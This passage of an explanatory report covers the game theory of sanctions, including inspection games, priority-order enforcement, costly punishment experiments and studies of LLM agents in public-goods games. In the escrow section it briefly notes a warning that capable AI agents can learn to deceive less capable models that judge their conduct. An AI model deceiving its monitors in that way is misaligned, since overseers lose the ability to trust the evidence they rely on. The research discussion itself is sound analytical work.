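- If inspector 1 fails to do so, inspector 2 fines inspector 1 the season after.
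- If inspector 2 fails, inspector 3 fines inspector 2, and if inspector 3 fails, inspector 1 fines inspector 3.
- Once an inspector has imposed the fine that is due, everyone starts afresh.

The crew gains 2 by violating and loses 5 a season later, so with a discount factor δ it complies if 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. An inspector who skips a fine saves 1 and loses 5 a season later, so inspectors impose fines if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. At δ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 4.5, which exceeds both the crew's gain and the inspector's saving. The chain of threats never ends, but it needs only three inspectors and one size of fine, and nobody pays anything on the equilibrium path.

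Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, calls this kind of arrangement a simple penal code. It consists of a path for the players to follow and one punishment path for each player, which begins whenever that player deviates, whatever the deviation was. A player who deviates from their own punishment faces it again from the start. The harbour has four players, so its code needs five paths. Abreu proved that in repeated games with simultaneous moves, simple penal codes can sustain every path of play that any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can.

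Restarting a punishment whenever someone deviates from it can give the sanctioner a reason to carry it out, without the threat of ever longer punishments. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe a game in which the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the victim gets 0. If punishers carry out each punishment only because they would otherwise face a longer one, the lengths grow without limit, and discounting makes the distant rounds too unimportant to deter anyone. For two players, their solution is that both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed period and then return to cooperation. Any deviation during that period restarts it. With more players, they give punishers a small reward afterwards.

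Timing can complicate this. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) studies punishers who can respond within the same round. In its example, a newcomer gets 0 by staying out of a market. If it enters with one product, the incumbent can accept, which gives each firm 6, or fight, which gives the newcomer 1 and the incumbent 5. If it enters with another product, each firm gets 3 and the incumbent cannot respond. In a second round, the two firms get equal payoffs of 6, 4 or 2, depending on how they coordinate.

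To keep the newcomer out, the second round must give each firm 6 if the newcomer stays out, 4 if the incumbent has fought, and 2 in all other cases. The newcomer then gets 6 in total by staying out and 5 by entering with either product, while the incumbent gets 9 by fighting and 8 by accepting. A single punishment for both kinds of entry would fail, because the incumbent would not fight if each firm got 2, and the newcomer would enter with the second product if each firm got 4. The incumbent's reward for fighting also goes to the newcomer, so the designer has to limit its use.

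### What can break the circle

Even patient inspectors can't sustain the circle if everyone knows which season is the last. No inspector will impose a fine in that season, because nobody will be there afterwards to punish a failure to fine. A violation in the season before therefore goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so no fines are imposed at all. An uncertain end avoids this problem. A 10% chance that each season is the last has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

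The inspectors must also be able to see whether their colleagues did their duty, and their interests must differ from those of the people they punish. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that it is impossible to give punishers an incentive to punish if they always receive the same payoff as the deviator.

Bribery is harder to deal with, because subgame perfection considers only players who deviate alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspector 1 loses 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 by letting the crew off, and the crew would pay up to 5 to escape the fine, so a bribe of 4 leaves both better off. To prevent this, the fine on inspector 1 would have to exceed 6/0.9, or about 6.7. But inspector 1 would then pay up to that much to bribe inspector 2, whose fine would have to exceed 8.5, and inspector 3's would have to exceed 10.6. Collusion therefore brings back the endless chain, with each inspector's fine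 having to be larger than the last. The agency in Hurwicz's example had a similar problem, because each level passed part of its bribes to the next.

The circle can also enforce bad rules. Suppose the inspectors demand a payment of 2 from the crew every season and treat refusal as the violation. Refusing saves the crew 2 now and costs it 5 next season. If the crew has nowhere better to go, the demand is therefore enforceable whenever δ is at least 0.4, the same threshold as for the quota. More generally, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. With three or more players, the possible payoffs must also vary enough to reward punishers separately. These outcomes include the social optimum and many worse ones.

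History has examples of the worse equilibria. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite recall that for much of the twentieth century, in a large part of the United States, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him risked being lynched. Lynching was murder under the written law, but if a policeman had arrested the killers, the jury would probably have seen no crime. According to Odorović, Basu explains some dictatorships similarly. People stay loyal because they expect others to punish disloyalty, even if the dictator could not hurt them directly.

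### Taking the choice away

The tyre-slashing exit needs no circle, because nobody has to decide to slash the tyres. A designer can imitate it with a deposit. Before the season, each crew pays 5 into escrow, where a third party holds the money on agreed terms. The crew gets it back at the end unless the harbour's scales have recorded a catch above the quota. If a program holds the deposit and applies the terms, the game tree no longer includes a choice by the authority. A violation then leads directly to a payoff of 0 for the crew, so the crew complies even in a season that everyone knows is the last.

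Pierucci and colleagues' governance graph applies this idea to AI agents. It removes much of the sanctioner's discretion, but people or programs still control the evidence that triggers a sanction.

A crew that is about to lose 5 will pay up to 5 for a false reading, so it now has a reason to bribe whoever runs the scales. If false readings are discovered 20% of the time, the operator's penalty must exceed 25 for honesty to be the better choice, and somebody has to impose that penalty. An AI agent that breaks the rules may not need a bribe if a less capable model judges the evidence, because Pierucci and colleagues warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive less capable models.

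Someone may also be able to change or pause the program. If the authority can, a crew that has violated can plead or pay to get its deposit back, and the authority must again choose whether to punish. If nobody can, mistakes are final, and a faulty scale could make every crew lose its deposit. Requiring several officials to agree makes the power to change the program harder to abuse. If three must agree and each would want at least 2 to take part in a fraud, the bribes total at least 6, which is more than the deposit is worth. But an innocent crew would also have to convince all three.

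Finally, a program would enforce whatever rules people write, taking a crew's deposit for refusing to pay tribute as reliably as for overfishing. Human officials sometimes protect people from a bad law by declining to enforce it, as they did in Connecticut. Automatic execution removes that protection because it leaves officials no chance to let violators off.

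## What happens when enforcement is costly or scarce?

Even when a program holds a crew's deposit, someone still has to weigh the catch, which takes time and money. The earlier calculations treated the probability of detection as a number the designer could set. In practice, it depends on whether an inspector thinks checking is worth the effort and on how many other violators the inspector has to deal with.

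### A crew and an inspector

Suppose that a crew gains 2 by exceeding its quota and pays a fine of 8 if an inspector checks its catch. Checking costs the inspector 1, and finding a violation is worth 4 to the inspector. The two choose at the same time. Counting compliance as 0 for the crew, the payoffs are as follows, with the crew's first:

| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
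| Crew violates | −6, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Crew complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the inspector and the crew both choose at random, because any pair of definite choices would give one of them a reason to switch. If the inspector were sure to check, the crew would comply. Checking would then waste 1, so the inspector would stay away. The crew would then violate, and the inspector would want to check again.

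The crew is willing to randomize only if violating and complying have the same expected payoff. If r is the probability of an inspection, this requires 2 − 8r = 0, so r = 0.25. The inspector must also be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If v is the probability of a violation, this requires 4v − 1 = 0, so v = 0.25.

The fine appears only in the crew's equation, which determines how often the inspector checks. Doubling the fine to 16 therefore halves the inspection rate to 0.125 and leaves the violation rate at 25%. The crew still pays an average of 0.5 per round in fines, because each fine is twice as large but half as frequent.

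In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) used this game to argue that penalties do not affect crime. He accused Becker and other economists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. The weather doesn't respond to what people do, but the police have less reason to patrol when drivers keep to the speed limit. Heavier penalties may reduce violations for a while, but the police then patrol less and violations return to their old level.

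Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect in this model. If the harbour paid every complying crew 1, the inspector would check half as often and a quarter of crews would still violate. Tsebelis concludes that a designer has to change the monitor's payoffs to reduce violations. For example, cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would halve the violation rate.

The result applies only to fines that would deter the crew if inspection were certain. With a fine of 1, the crew would violate every time and the inspector would check every time. Raising the fine from 1 to 8 therefore reduces violations from 100% to 25%, but raising it further has no effect.

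In support, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by Nagin, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This support is weak because the finding could have other explanations, such as offenders caring little about distant years in prison. A better test would be whether the police enforce the law less when penalties rise.

### Announcing the inspection rate

Tsebelis argues that the police could not keep patrolling above the equilibrium rate, because the public would stop violating and the police would then want to cut back. This applies to police who can change their plans from day to day. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in the survey *Inspection games*, instead consider an inspector who acts as a leader, announcing a strategy and committing to it before the other side chooses.

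If the inspector commits to checking 26% of catches, violating gives the crew 2 − 0.26 × 8 = −0.08, so it always complies. Checking one more catch in a hundred reduces violations from 25% to zero. With a fine of 16, a rate of 13% would be enough. A heavier fine then allows fewer inspections without increasing violations, as in Becker's argument. It can also reduce violations. If the harbour can check only 20% of catches, a fine of 8 is too low to deter the crew, but a fine of 16 is enough.

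Whether the inspector would want to commit depends on why finding a violation is worth 4. If the 4 is a bounty, the inspector averages 0 without commitment and −0.26 with it, because crews that always comply leave no bounties to collect. If the 4 is damage to the fishery that an inspection prevents, the inspector averages −1 without commitment and −0.26 with it. An authority that wants to protect the fishery should therefore commit, but it may have to limit the discretion of an inspector who is paid by results. For instance, it could choose which boats to inspect by public lottery and pay the inspector a fixed salary.

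### Inspectors who keep the fines

Tsebelis's result also assumes that the inspector gains nothing from a larger fine. Suppose instead that the inspector keeps the fine of 8 on top of the 4. The inspector is then indifferent when 12v − 1 = 0, so the violation rate is about 8%. Doubling the fine reduces it to 5%. The fine now deters violations because it makes inspections more profitable. (It also gives the inspector a reason to fine crews that complied, as the harbour authority had when it kept part of the fine.)

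Bonuses can have the opposite effect if the inspector pays them. Suppose the inspector has to pay 1 to every crew it inspects and finds compliant. Inspecting becomes less attractive, so the equilibrium violation rate, at which the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, rises from 25% to 40%.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested predictions of this kind in *Encouraging Compliance*. Standard theory predicted that fines would reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance would increase them. In their experiment, participants acting as workers chose high or low effort, and those acting as employers could pay to inspect them. Fines did deter low effort. *Bankers, beware*, a University of Nottingham briefing on an earlier version of the study, adds that bonuses did not make people work harder. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than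 with bonuses. The gain went to employers, since workers earned less than they did without fines.

Rauhut (2009) tested Tsebelis's claim directly with a new laboratory design in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* and found that heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts. But in two experiments reported by Rauhut and Junker (2009), punishment also deterred crime, which they attribute to limits in people's strategic reasoning. A person who sees the fine double may stop violating without working out that the inspector will expect this and check less. If inspectors are also slow to adjust, the deterrent effect can last. Tsebelis is therefore probably right that heavier penalties reduce monitoring, but wrong that this cancels out their whole effect on violations.

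In a 1990 exchange over Tsebelis's article, subtitled *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, the political scientists Bianco and Ordeshook also questioned whether a two-player game played once can represent crime and policing. Adding more players matters a great deal when the sanctioner can punish only a few of them.

### Ten agents and two sanctions

Suppose ten agents each gain 2 by violating. The sanctioner sees every violation but can impose only two sanctions of 6 per round, and it picks the violators to punish at random. A lone violator is certain to lose 6. If all ten violate, each has a one in five chance of a sanction and expects to lose 1.2.

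| Number of violators | 1 or 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction for each | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

An agent does better to comply if nobody else violates and to violate if everybody else does, so universal compliance and universal violation are both equilibria. The tipping point is six violators, where the expected sanction equals the gain. Violators have a reason to stop when there are fewer than six, and compliers have a reason to start violating when there are more.

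The running example also had two equilibria when the sanction was between 2 and 4, because in the base game the gain from violating was larger if the other player violated too. Here the gain is always 2, and the agents affect one another only because they share the sanctioner's limited capacity. The criminologist Mark Kleiman calls this "enforcement swamping" and compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in large groups.

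*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005), a report for the US Department of Justice, gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in a car park meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter has a 10% chance of a ticket and pays $3 on average, so parking illegally costs less than parking legally. If 100 or fewer do, each is certain to get a ticket, and parking legally costs less. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, when the average fine equals the $10 fee.

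More capacity can lead to less punishment. With the ten agents, the number of sanctions imposed on a group that starts out violating depends on capacity like this:

| Sanctions available per round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction if all violate | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sanctions imposed once agents have adjusted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A sanctioner that went from two sanctions to three would see more punishment and no fewer violations, and might conclude that enforcement does not work. With four sanctions, violating no longer benefits an agent even if everyone else violates, so all ten comply. The sanctioner can then use the extra capacity elsewhere, because two sanctions are enough to maintain compliance unless several agents start violating together.

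The transition can require many sanctions, though. If the agents take a while to notice the change, the sanctioner will at first impose four per round. Kleiman suggests using overwhelming force for a short time, on the grounds that people notice sooner when punishment becomes certain than when it becomes somewhat more likely. With ten attendants, a commuter who parks illegally three days in a row gets three tickets, which would have had a one in a thousand chance of happening under the old system.

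### Announcing an order of priority

A sanctioner that has only two sanctions can still remove the bad equilibrium without changing their size or number. It numbers the agents from 1 to 10 and announces that it will always punish the violators with the lowest numbers.

1. Agent 1 will certainly lose 6 by violating, whatever the others do, and so complies. The same is true of agent 2, because there are two sanctions.
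2. Agents 3 and 4 can work out that agents 1 and 2 will comply. Both sanctions will then be free for them, so they comply as well.
3. The same reasoning applies to agents 5 and 6, then 7 and 8, and finally 9 and 10.

Universal compliance is now the only equilibrium, and the sanctioner never has to punish anyone. This is another form of divide and conquer, with unequal risks of punishment instead of unequal sanctions. In theory, a single sanction would be enough for any number of agents. In Kleiman's car park, the attendant would ticket from the front. The first 100 illegal parkers would be certain to get a ticket. Once they gave up, the next 100 would be certain to get one, and so on through the whole car park.

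The order in which the sanctioner punishes violators matters if some agents are hard to deter. Suppose that two of the ten gain 7 by violating, so a sanction of 6 cannot deter them. If the sanctioner puts these two first, they use up both sanctions in every round and the other eight can violate freely. If it puts them last, the other eight comply and it punishes the two who violate. A sanctioner with little capacity should therefore put the agents it cannot deter last.

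The scheme is also open to collusion. If all ten violated, they would gain 20 and lose 12 in sanctions, so the last eight could compensate the first two and still be better off.

Kleiman and Beau Kilmer developed the argument in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), using game theory and computer simulations. They found that concentrating sanctions on some offenders takes less punishment to tip a group into compliance than spreading them at random, especially if warnings come first. The simulations depend on assumptions about how offenders respond. In the blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman cites two American programmes as signs that the idea is practical: HOPE, which enforced the conditions of probation, and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point that involved few arrests. Both illustrate the idea, but neither isolates the effect of a priority order.

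Operation Ceasefire, a programme to reduce gang killings in several American cities, comes closer to the theory. It publicly prioritised homicides in the order they happened, so no gang wanted to be the first to kill. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) reports that the programme had varying success.

### Priority orders in the laboratory

Chassang and colleagues ran their own test online, with groups of ten people. Each player had 100 points and owed 100 in tax, but could settle for about 90 during a 45-second round. The experimenter could then collect the full 100 from only one of the players who had not settled.

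| Treatment | Share who settled |
|---|---|
| Experimenter picks a non-settler at random | 44% |
| Players know their place in the order | 51% |
| Players also see their place change as others settle | 76% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Announcing an order did little by itself, probably because the tenth player has to trust nine others to reason correctly. Live updates made that trust unnecessary, because players could see when everyone ahead of them had settled and know that they were next.

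### Collecting property tax in Lima

The same researchers also tested the idea on real taxpayers in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) describe the trial in a later paper with almost the same title, and believe it is the first field experiment on divide and conquer. The district's bottleneck was garnishment (taking unpaid tax from people's bank accounts), which it could do only about 400 times a month.

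Some taxpayers cannot pay however certain the punishment is, and each of them uses up enforcement capacity. Suppose there are 100 taxpayers, the city can garnish 10, and one taxpayer in five cannot pay. The chain of compliance then reaches only about the 50th person, because the city has by then used all ten garnishments on people without the money. Kapon and colleagues therefore rank taxpayers by the amount owed multiplied by the odds that they can pay, which are the chance that they can divided by the chance that they cannot. Somebody who owes 100 and has a 90% chance of being able to pay scores 900, and comes before somebody who owes 300 and has a 50% chance, who scores 300.

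The trial covered 13,432 people who were late with their tax in 2021. For half of them, the city followed its usual procedure of sending notices and legal writs in bulk and later garnishing some who had not paid. It ranked the other half and told the top 400 that it would begin collecting by a fixed date, on average six weeks away. As people paid, the next in the ranking took their places.

The city garnished almost the same number of people in each half, 533 under the priority system and 531 under the usual one. Over five months it collected 9.2% more from the priority half, or 7.5% more in a model that reduces the influence of a few large payments. It also issued about a third as many writs to that half. The advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because the priority system took less work and its staff used some of the spare time to help with the other half.

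The order of priority may not explain the trial's whole effect, because letters to the top group were also more forceful and set a clear deadline. Some results also do not fit the theory. Writs raised payments about as much as top priority did, even though the city followed through on only 31% of unpaid writs in the usual system, compared with 97% in the priority system. And letters to the lowest group, which implied that the city would not get to them soon, may have made people slightly less likely to pay. In the model, those at the back of the queue comply because they expect everyone in front to do so, but real taxpayers may conclude that they are safe for now.

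People also took time to pay, which made it harder to decide how many to threaten at once. In an example from the paper, a city has 50 days, can collect by force from 20 people every 10 days, and has to wait 10 days for people to respond to a threat. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, 100 people will have paid. If it threatens 50 at a time, the threats are less credible and perhaps only 60% pay, but that is still 150 people, and the city can collect by force from the other 20 in each batch. Jesús María likewise threatened about twice as many people as it could garnish. In the top group, 371 people missed their deadlines, and Jesús María garnished 353 of them, on average 19 days late.

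## Can agents set up and enforce sanctions among themselves?

A harbour that cannot afford enough inspectors might let the crews punish one another. The crews are on the water anyway and often know who is cheating. But punishing a cheat takes time or money, and every crew benefits from it, including those that did nothing to help.

### The second-order problem

Suppose that four crews each start the season with 20 and can pay any part of it into a fund for restocking the fishery. Every 1 in the fund produces fish worth 1.6, which the crews share equally. Economists call such a fund a public good, because every crew benefits from it whether or not it paid. A crew that pays in 1 gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6. If all four pay in 20, each ends up with 32, and if nobody pays, each keeps 20. If one crew withholds its 20 while the others pay, it ends up with 44 and the others get 24. Its gain from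 withholding, called the deviation gain, is 12 whatever the others do.

Suppose any crew can spend 1 to destroy 3 of another crew's money. If one crew spends 5 to punish the crew that withheld, that crew is left with 29, less than the 32 it would have had by paying. If this persuades it to pay next season, each of the other three gets 32 instead of 24. The punisher is then 3 better off overall, but a crew that left the punishing to another is 8 better off, so each would rather wait for another to act. In the last season, or if the crews move to a different harbour every year, the punisher loses 5 and gets nothing back.

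Price (2002) describes punishment as itself a public good. People who pay into the fund but leave the punishing to others are "second-order free riders", and they should end up better off than the punishers.

In a 1986 experiment in Japan, the sociologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether groups of four would solve this problem. Members could contribute to a public good and also pay into a second fund, which was used to penalise whoever had contributed least to the public good. People who trusted others less paid more into the penalty fund, apparently because they saw that voluntary cooperation would fail and preferred to pay for enforcement. The main findings held when Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups in North America. The Americans were more trusting and cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no penalty fund.

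### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

One answer to second-order free riders is to punish them too, as the harbour's circle of inspectors did. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson applied the idea to the evolution of behaviour in groups, where strategies spread if they do better than others. They considered "moralistic" strategies, which punish anyone who breaks a rule or fails to punish when they should.

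Suppose that all four crews are moralists and together take 15 from any offender. A crew that withholds its 20 gains 12 but loses 15. A crew that pays but refuses to punish an offender saves a little, but then also loses 15. Neither deviation is worthwhile. The duty to punish takes little from each crew, because there is hardly ever anyone to punish when everyone follows the rule.

This argument holds even if the rule is a bad one. If the rule were that every crew must throw 12 into the sea each season, a crew that refused would again save 12 and lose 15. Boyd and Richerson acknowledged this in their title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A moralistic rule can also be hard to establish. A lone moralist among three crews that withhold would have to spend 15 every season to punish them all, but would have only 8 left after paying into the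 fund.

### People punish even when it does not pay

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play a game with the same payoffs as the restocking fund. If all the players care only about money and know when the game will end, nobody should punish or contribute in any round, for the same reason that the circle of inspectors breaks down when everyone knows which season is last.

In their 2000 study, this prediction failed badly. Contributions fell over ten rounds when punishment was impossible and rose when it was possible. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of participants contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment.

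In 2002, Fehr and Gächter tested whether people punish even when they can't get more out of the same partners later. They put 240 students into new groups after every round, so that no two people met twice. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target. Of the participants, 84% punished somebody at least once, and contributions rose from round to round. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on people who had contributed less. Participants said that free riders made them angry, which may be why they paid to punish strangers. Anger can solve the second-order problem because it makes punishing worthwhile to the punisher, regardless of who else benefits.

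In these experiments the researchers decided whether punishment was possible, but in a 2006 study Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the sanctioning group at first. By the end, 93% were in it and 86% were contributing at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to nothing.

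The players' choices make sense once the sanctioning group is well established. Its members earn more because they contribute more, and they rarely have to punish anybody, so a second-order free rider saves very little by leaving the punishing to others. Starting the group is harder because it takes a lot of punishing, and some people have to be willing to pay for that before it has made the group attractive.

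### When people punish the cooperators

People can also punish those who contribute. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment again removed three from the player punished.

Participants everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities, such as Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The study calls this antisocial punishment. One likely motive is revenge, since a free rider who has been punished may suspect the highest contributors and punish them in return. The more antisocial punishment there was, the less punishment increased cooperation. With punishment available, participants in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average and those in Athens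 fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar conduct, and where the rule of law was weaker.

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange) combines the results of many experiments and finds that punishment raises cooperation more in high-trust societies. This may be because people have to count on one another to punish the right targets. Groups with little trust may therefore be bad at policing themselves, even though they may need it most because their members would not otherwise cooperate.

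People may also not behave like this outside the laboratory. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment works in experiments, but argues that neither ethnographic evidence nor the history of shared resources supports the idea that real groups sustain cooperation this way. Communities' own institutions tend to let people punish others at little loss to themselves, and to keep the same people dealing with one another indefinitely. For example, a village can stop lending its boats to a cheat without spending anything, whereas people in the experiments could punish someone only by paying to do so.

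### Promises that backfire

Agents could avoid the problem of who punishes by making binding agreements before they act. Varian's players did this in a prisoner's dilemma, where each offered to pay the other for cooperating. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie 2002, final version 2005) shows that the success of such offers depends on restricting what players can offer. In its model, players can promise each other any payments, depending on what everyone does, and a court is assumed to enforce the promises.

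In their example, two players can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by withholding their unit, so joint contribution is an equilibrium. But player 1 can do better with a different promise. Suppose player 2 still offers 2, while player 1 promises to pay 1.1 to player 2 for every unit that *either* of them contributes.

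| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Player 1 does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Withholding is now dominant for player 1. Player 2 can see this and contributes alone, since 0.1 is better than 0. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

Player 1's promise compensates player 2 for contributing alone, which requires a payment of only slightly more than 1. It also acts as a fine on player 1 for contributing, so player 2's offer of 2 is worth only 0.9 to player 1, too little to make contributing worthwhile.

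Player 2 could do the same. Jackson and Wilkie prove that a combination of definite promises can be an equilibrium only if it gives each player at least what they could secure by being the only one to make promises. Here each player could secure 3 that way, but their payoffs never total more than 4, so no combination of definite promises is an equilibrium. The players therefore choose their promises at random, and the outcome is inefficient, even though both know all the payoffs and the court is perfect.

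This problem does not arise in the running example. A player who wanted the other to comply alone would have to pay more than 4 and would be left with less than 1. Joint compliance can therefore survive, supported by each player's promise to pay the other 2 for violating alone. This promise is a self-imposed sanction at the Nash threshold.

More generally, Jackson and Wilkie's theorem implies that joint compliance in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma can survive this kind of bargaining only if a player gains at least as much from violating when the other player violates as when the other complies. The running example meets this condition because the gains are 4 and 2, respectively, but the public goods example fails it because they are 1 and 2.

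### Third parties and smaller promises

A third player makes agreement easier, even one who takes no part in the game. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if he breaks the agreement. With two players, the other can cancel this promise by promising to hand M back. With three, a player who tried to cancel it alone would have to hand back 2M after receiving only M, so the promise binds. Jackson and Wilkie prove that three or more players can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some existing equilibrium. The extra player has the same role as the third party that held the crews' deposits in escrow. But if players can form coalitions, all the others could cancel a promise together, and the two-player problem may return.

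Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, limit the size of each promise instead. In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest if both players choose B, but player 2 would lose by it, so both choose A. The players now make promises in rounds, and neither can promise more than 1 per round for any outcome. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 another 1 if both choose B. After the six rounds, choosing B together would give player 2 a payoff of 3 and player 1 a payoff of 4. If either player departs from this plan, both stop making promises and choose A.

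The threat to go back to A is credible because switching to B while the other chooses A would lower a player's payoff by 2, and a single promise of at most 1 is too small to change that. A large promise could have removed the threat in one step. Geffner and colleagues prove that, starting from any equilibrium that meets a technical condition, the players can use this procedure to reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves them all strictly better off. Worse equilibria may remain, however.

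Requiring consent is another way to prevent one-sided manipulation. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes Ellingsen and Paltseva's extension of Jackson and Wilkie's model, in which players propose contracts with rewards and punishments and the others sign or reject them. All these schemes let agents choose their own sanctions, but they still need somebody to enforce them.

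### Language models choose an institution

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

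The study compared ordinary chat models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
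| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The five reasoning models, at the bottom of the table, contributed less than the four others, and most of them chose the sanctioning group less often. The exception was o3-mini at its medium setting, which always chose that group but contributed only about half its tokens. o1-mini wrote in its reasoning that without sanctions it would earn the most by contributing nothing. This is correct and also explains why a self-interested agent might prefer a group with sanctions.

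The successful models cooperated differently from people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that Gürerk's participants punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. The successful models' cooperation therefore provides little evidence about whether AI agents would pay to deter free riders.

The sample is also small, with five runs for most models and only one each for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting. The researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025, mostly on models from 2024. Newer models may behave differently.

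### More punishment, fewer contributions

In the human experiments, adding punishment raised contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether it does the same for AI agents. The study used the design of Herrmann and colleagues, in which groups of four play ten rounds. It tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

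Punishment lowered contributions in the final round at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In Teo's comparison data from humans, it raised them by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The results differ partly because the models had less room to improve. Without punishment, the models still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round, whereas human contributions collapsed.

The models also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. Agents that were punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so this was not revenge. The largest model punished low contributors more, but contributions still fell slightly. Teo warns that these targeting patterns were unstable. The program that read the agents' answers counted unreadable ones as no punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish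 more than was recorded.

These are small, old models, and the result may not apply to stronger ones. It still illustrates that agents need some skill to run a sanctioning system. Punishment that falls mainly on contributors lowers the payoff from contributing, just as wrongful fines do.

Cooperation can also rise while the agents become worse off, so a designer who measures only contributions can mistake a harmful change for a success. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models from 2024 (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played a public goods game with punishment. Letting each agent send a one-word message raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation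 and punishment.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways for agents to sustain cooperation. It tested newer models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B) as well as GPT-4o from May 2024. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player's self-interest conflicts with the common good. Every agent was told to maximise its own points.

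Without any help, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. This casts doubt on the idea that reasoning alone makes models selfish. The instructions may matter as much as reasoning, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal.

The study then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** agents play the same partner again with a probability of 80% after each round.
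- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round but can see what each new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** agents can hand their decision to a program, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

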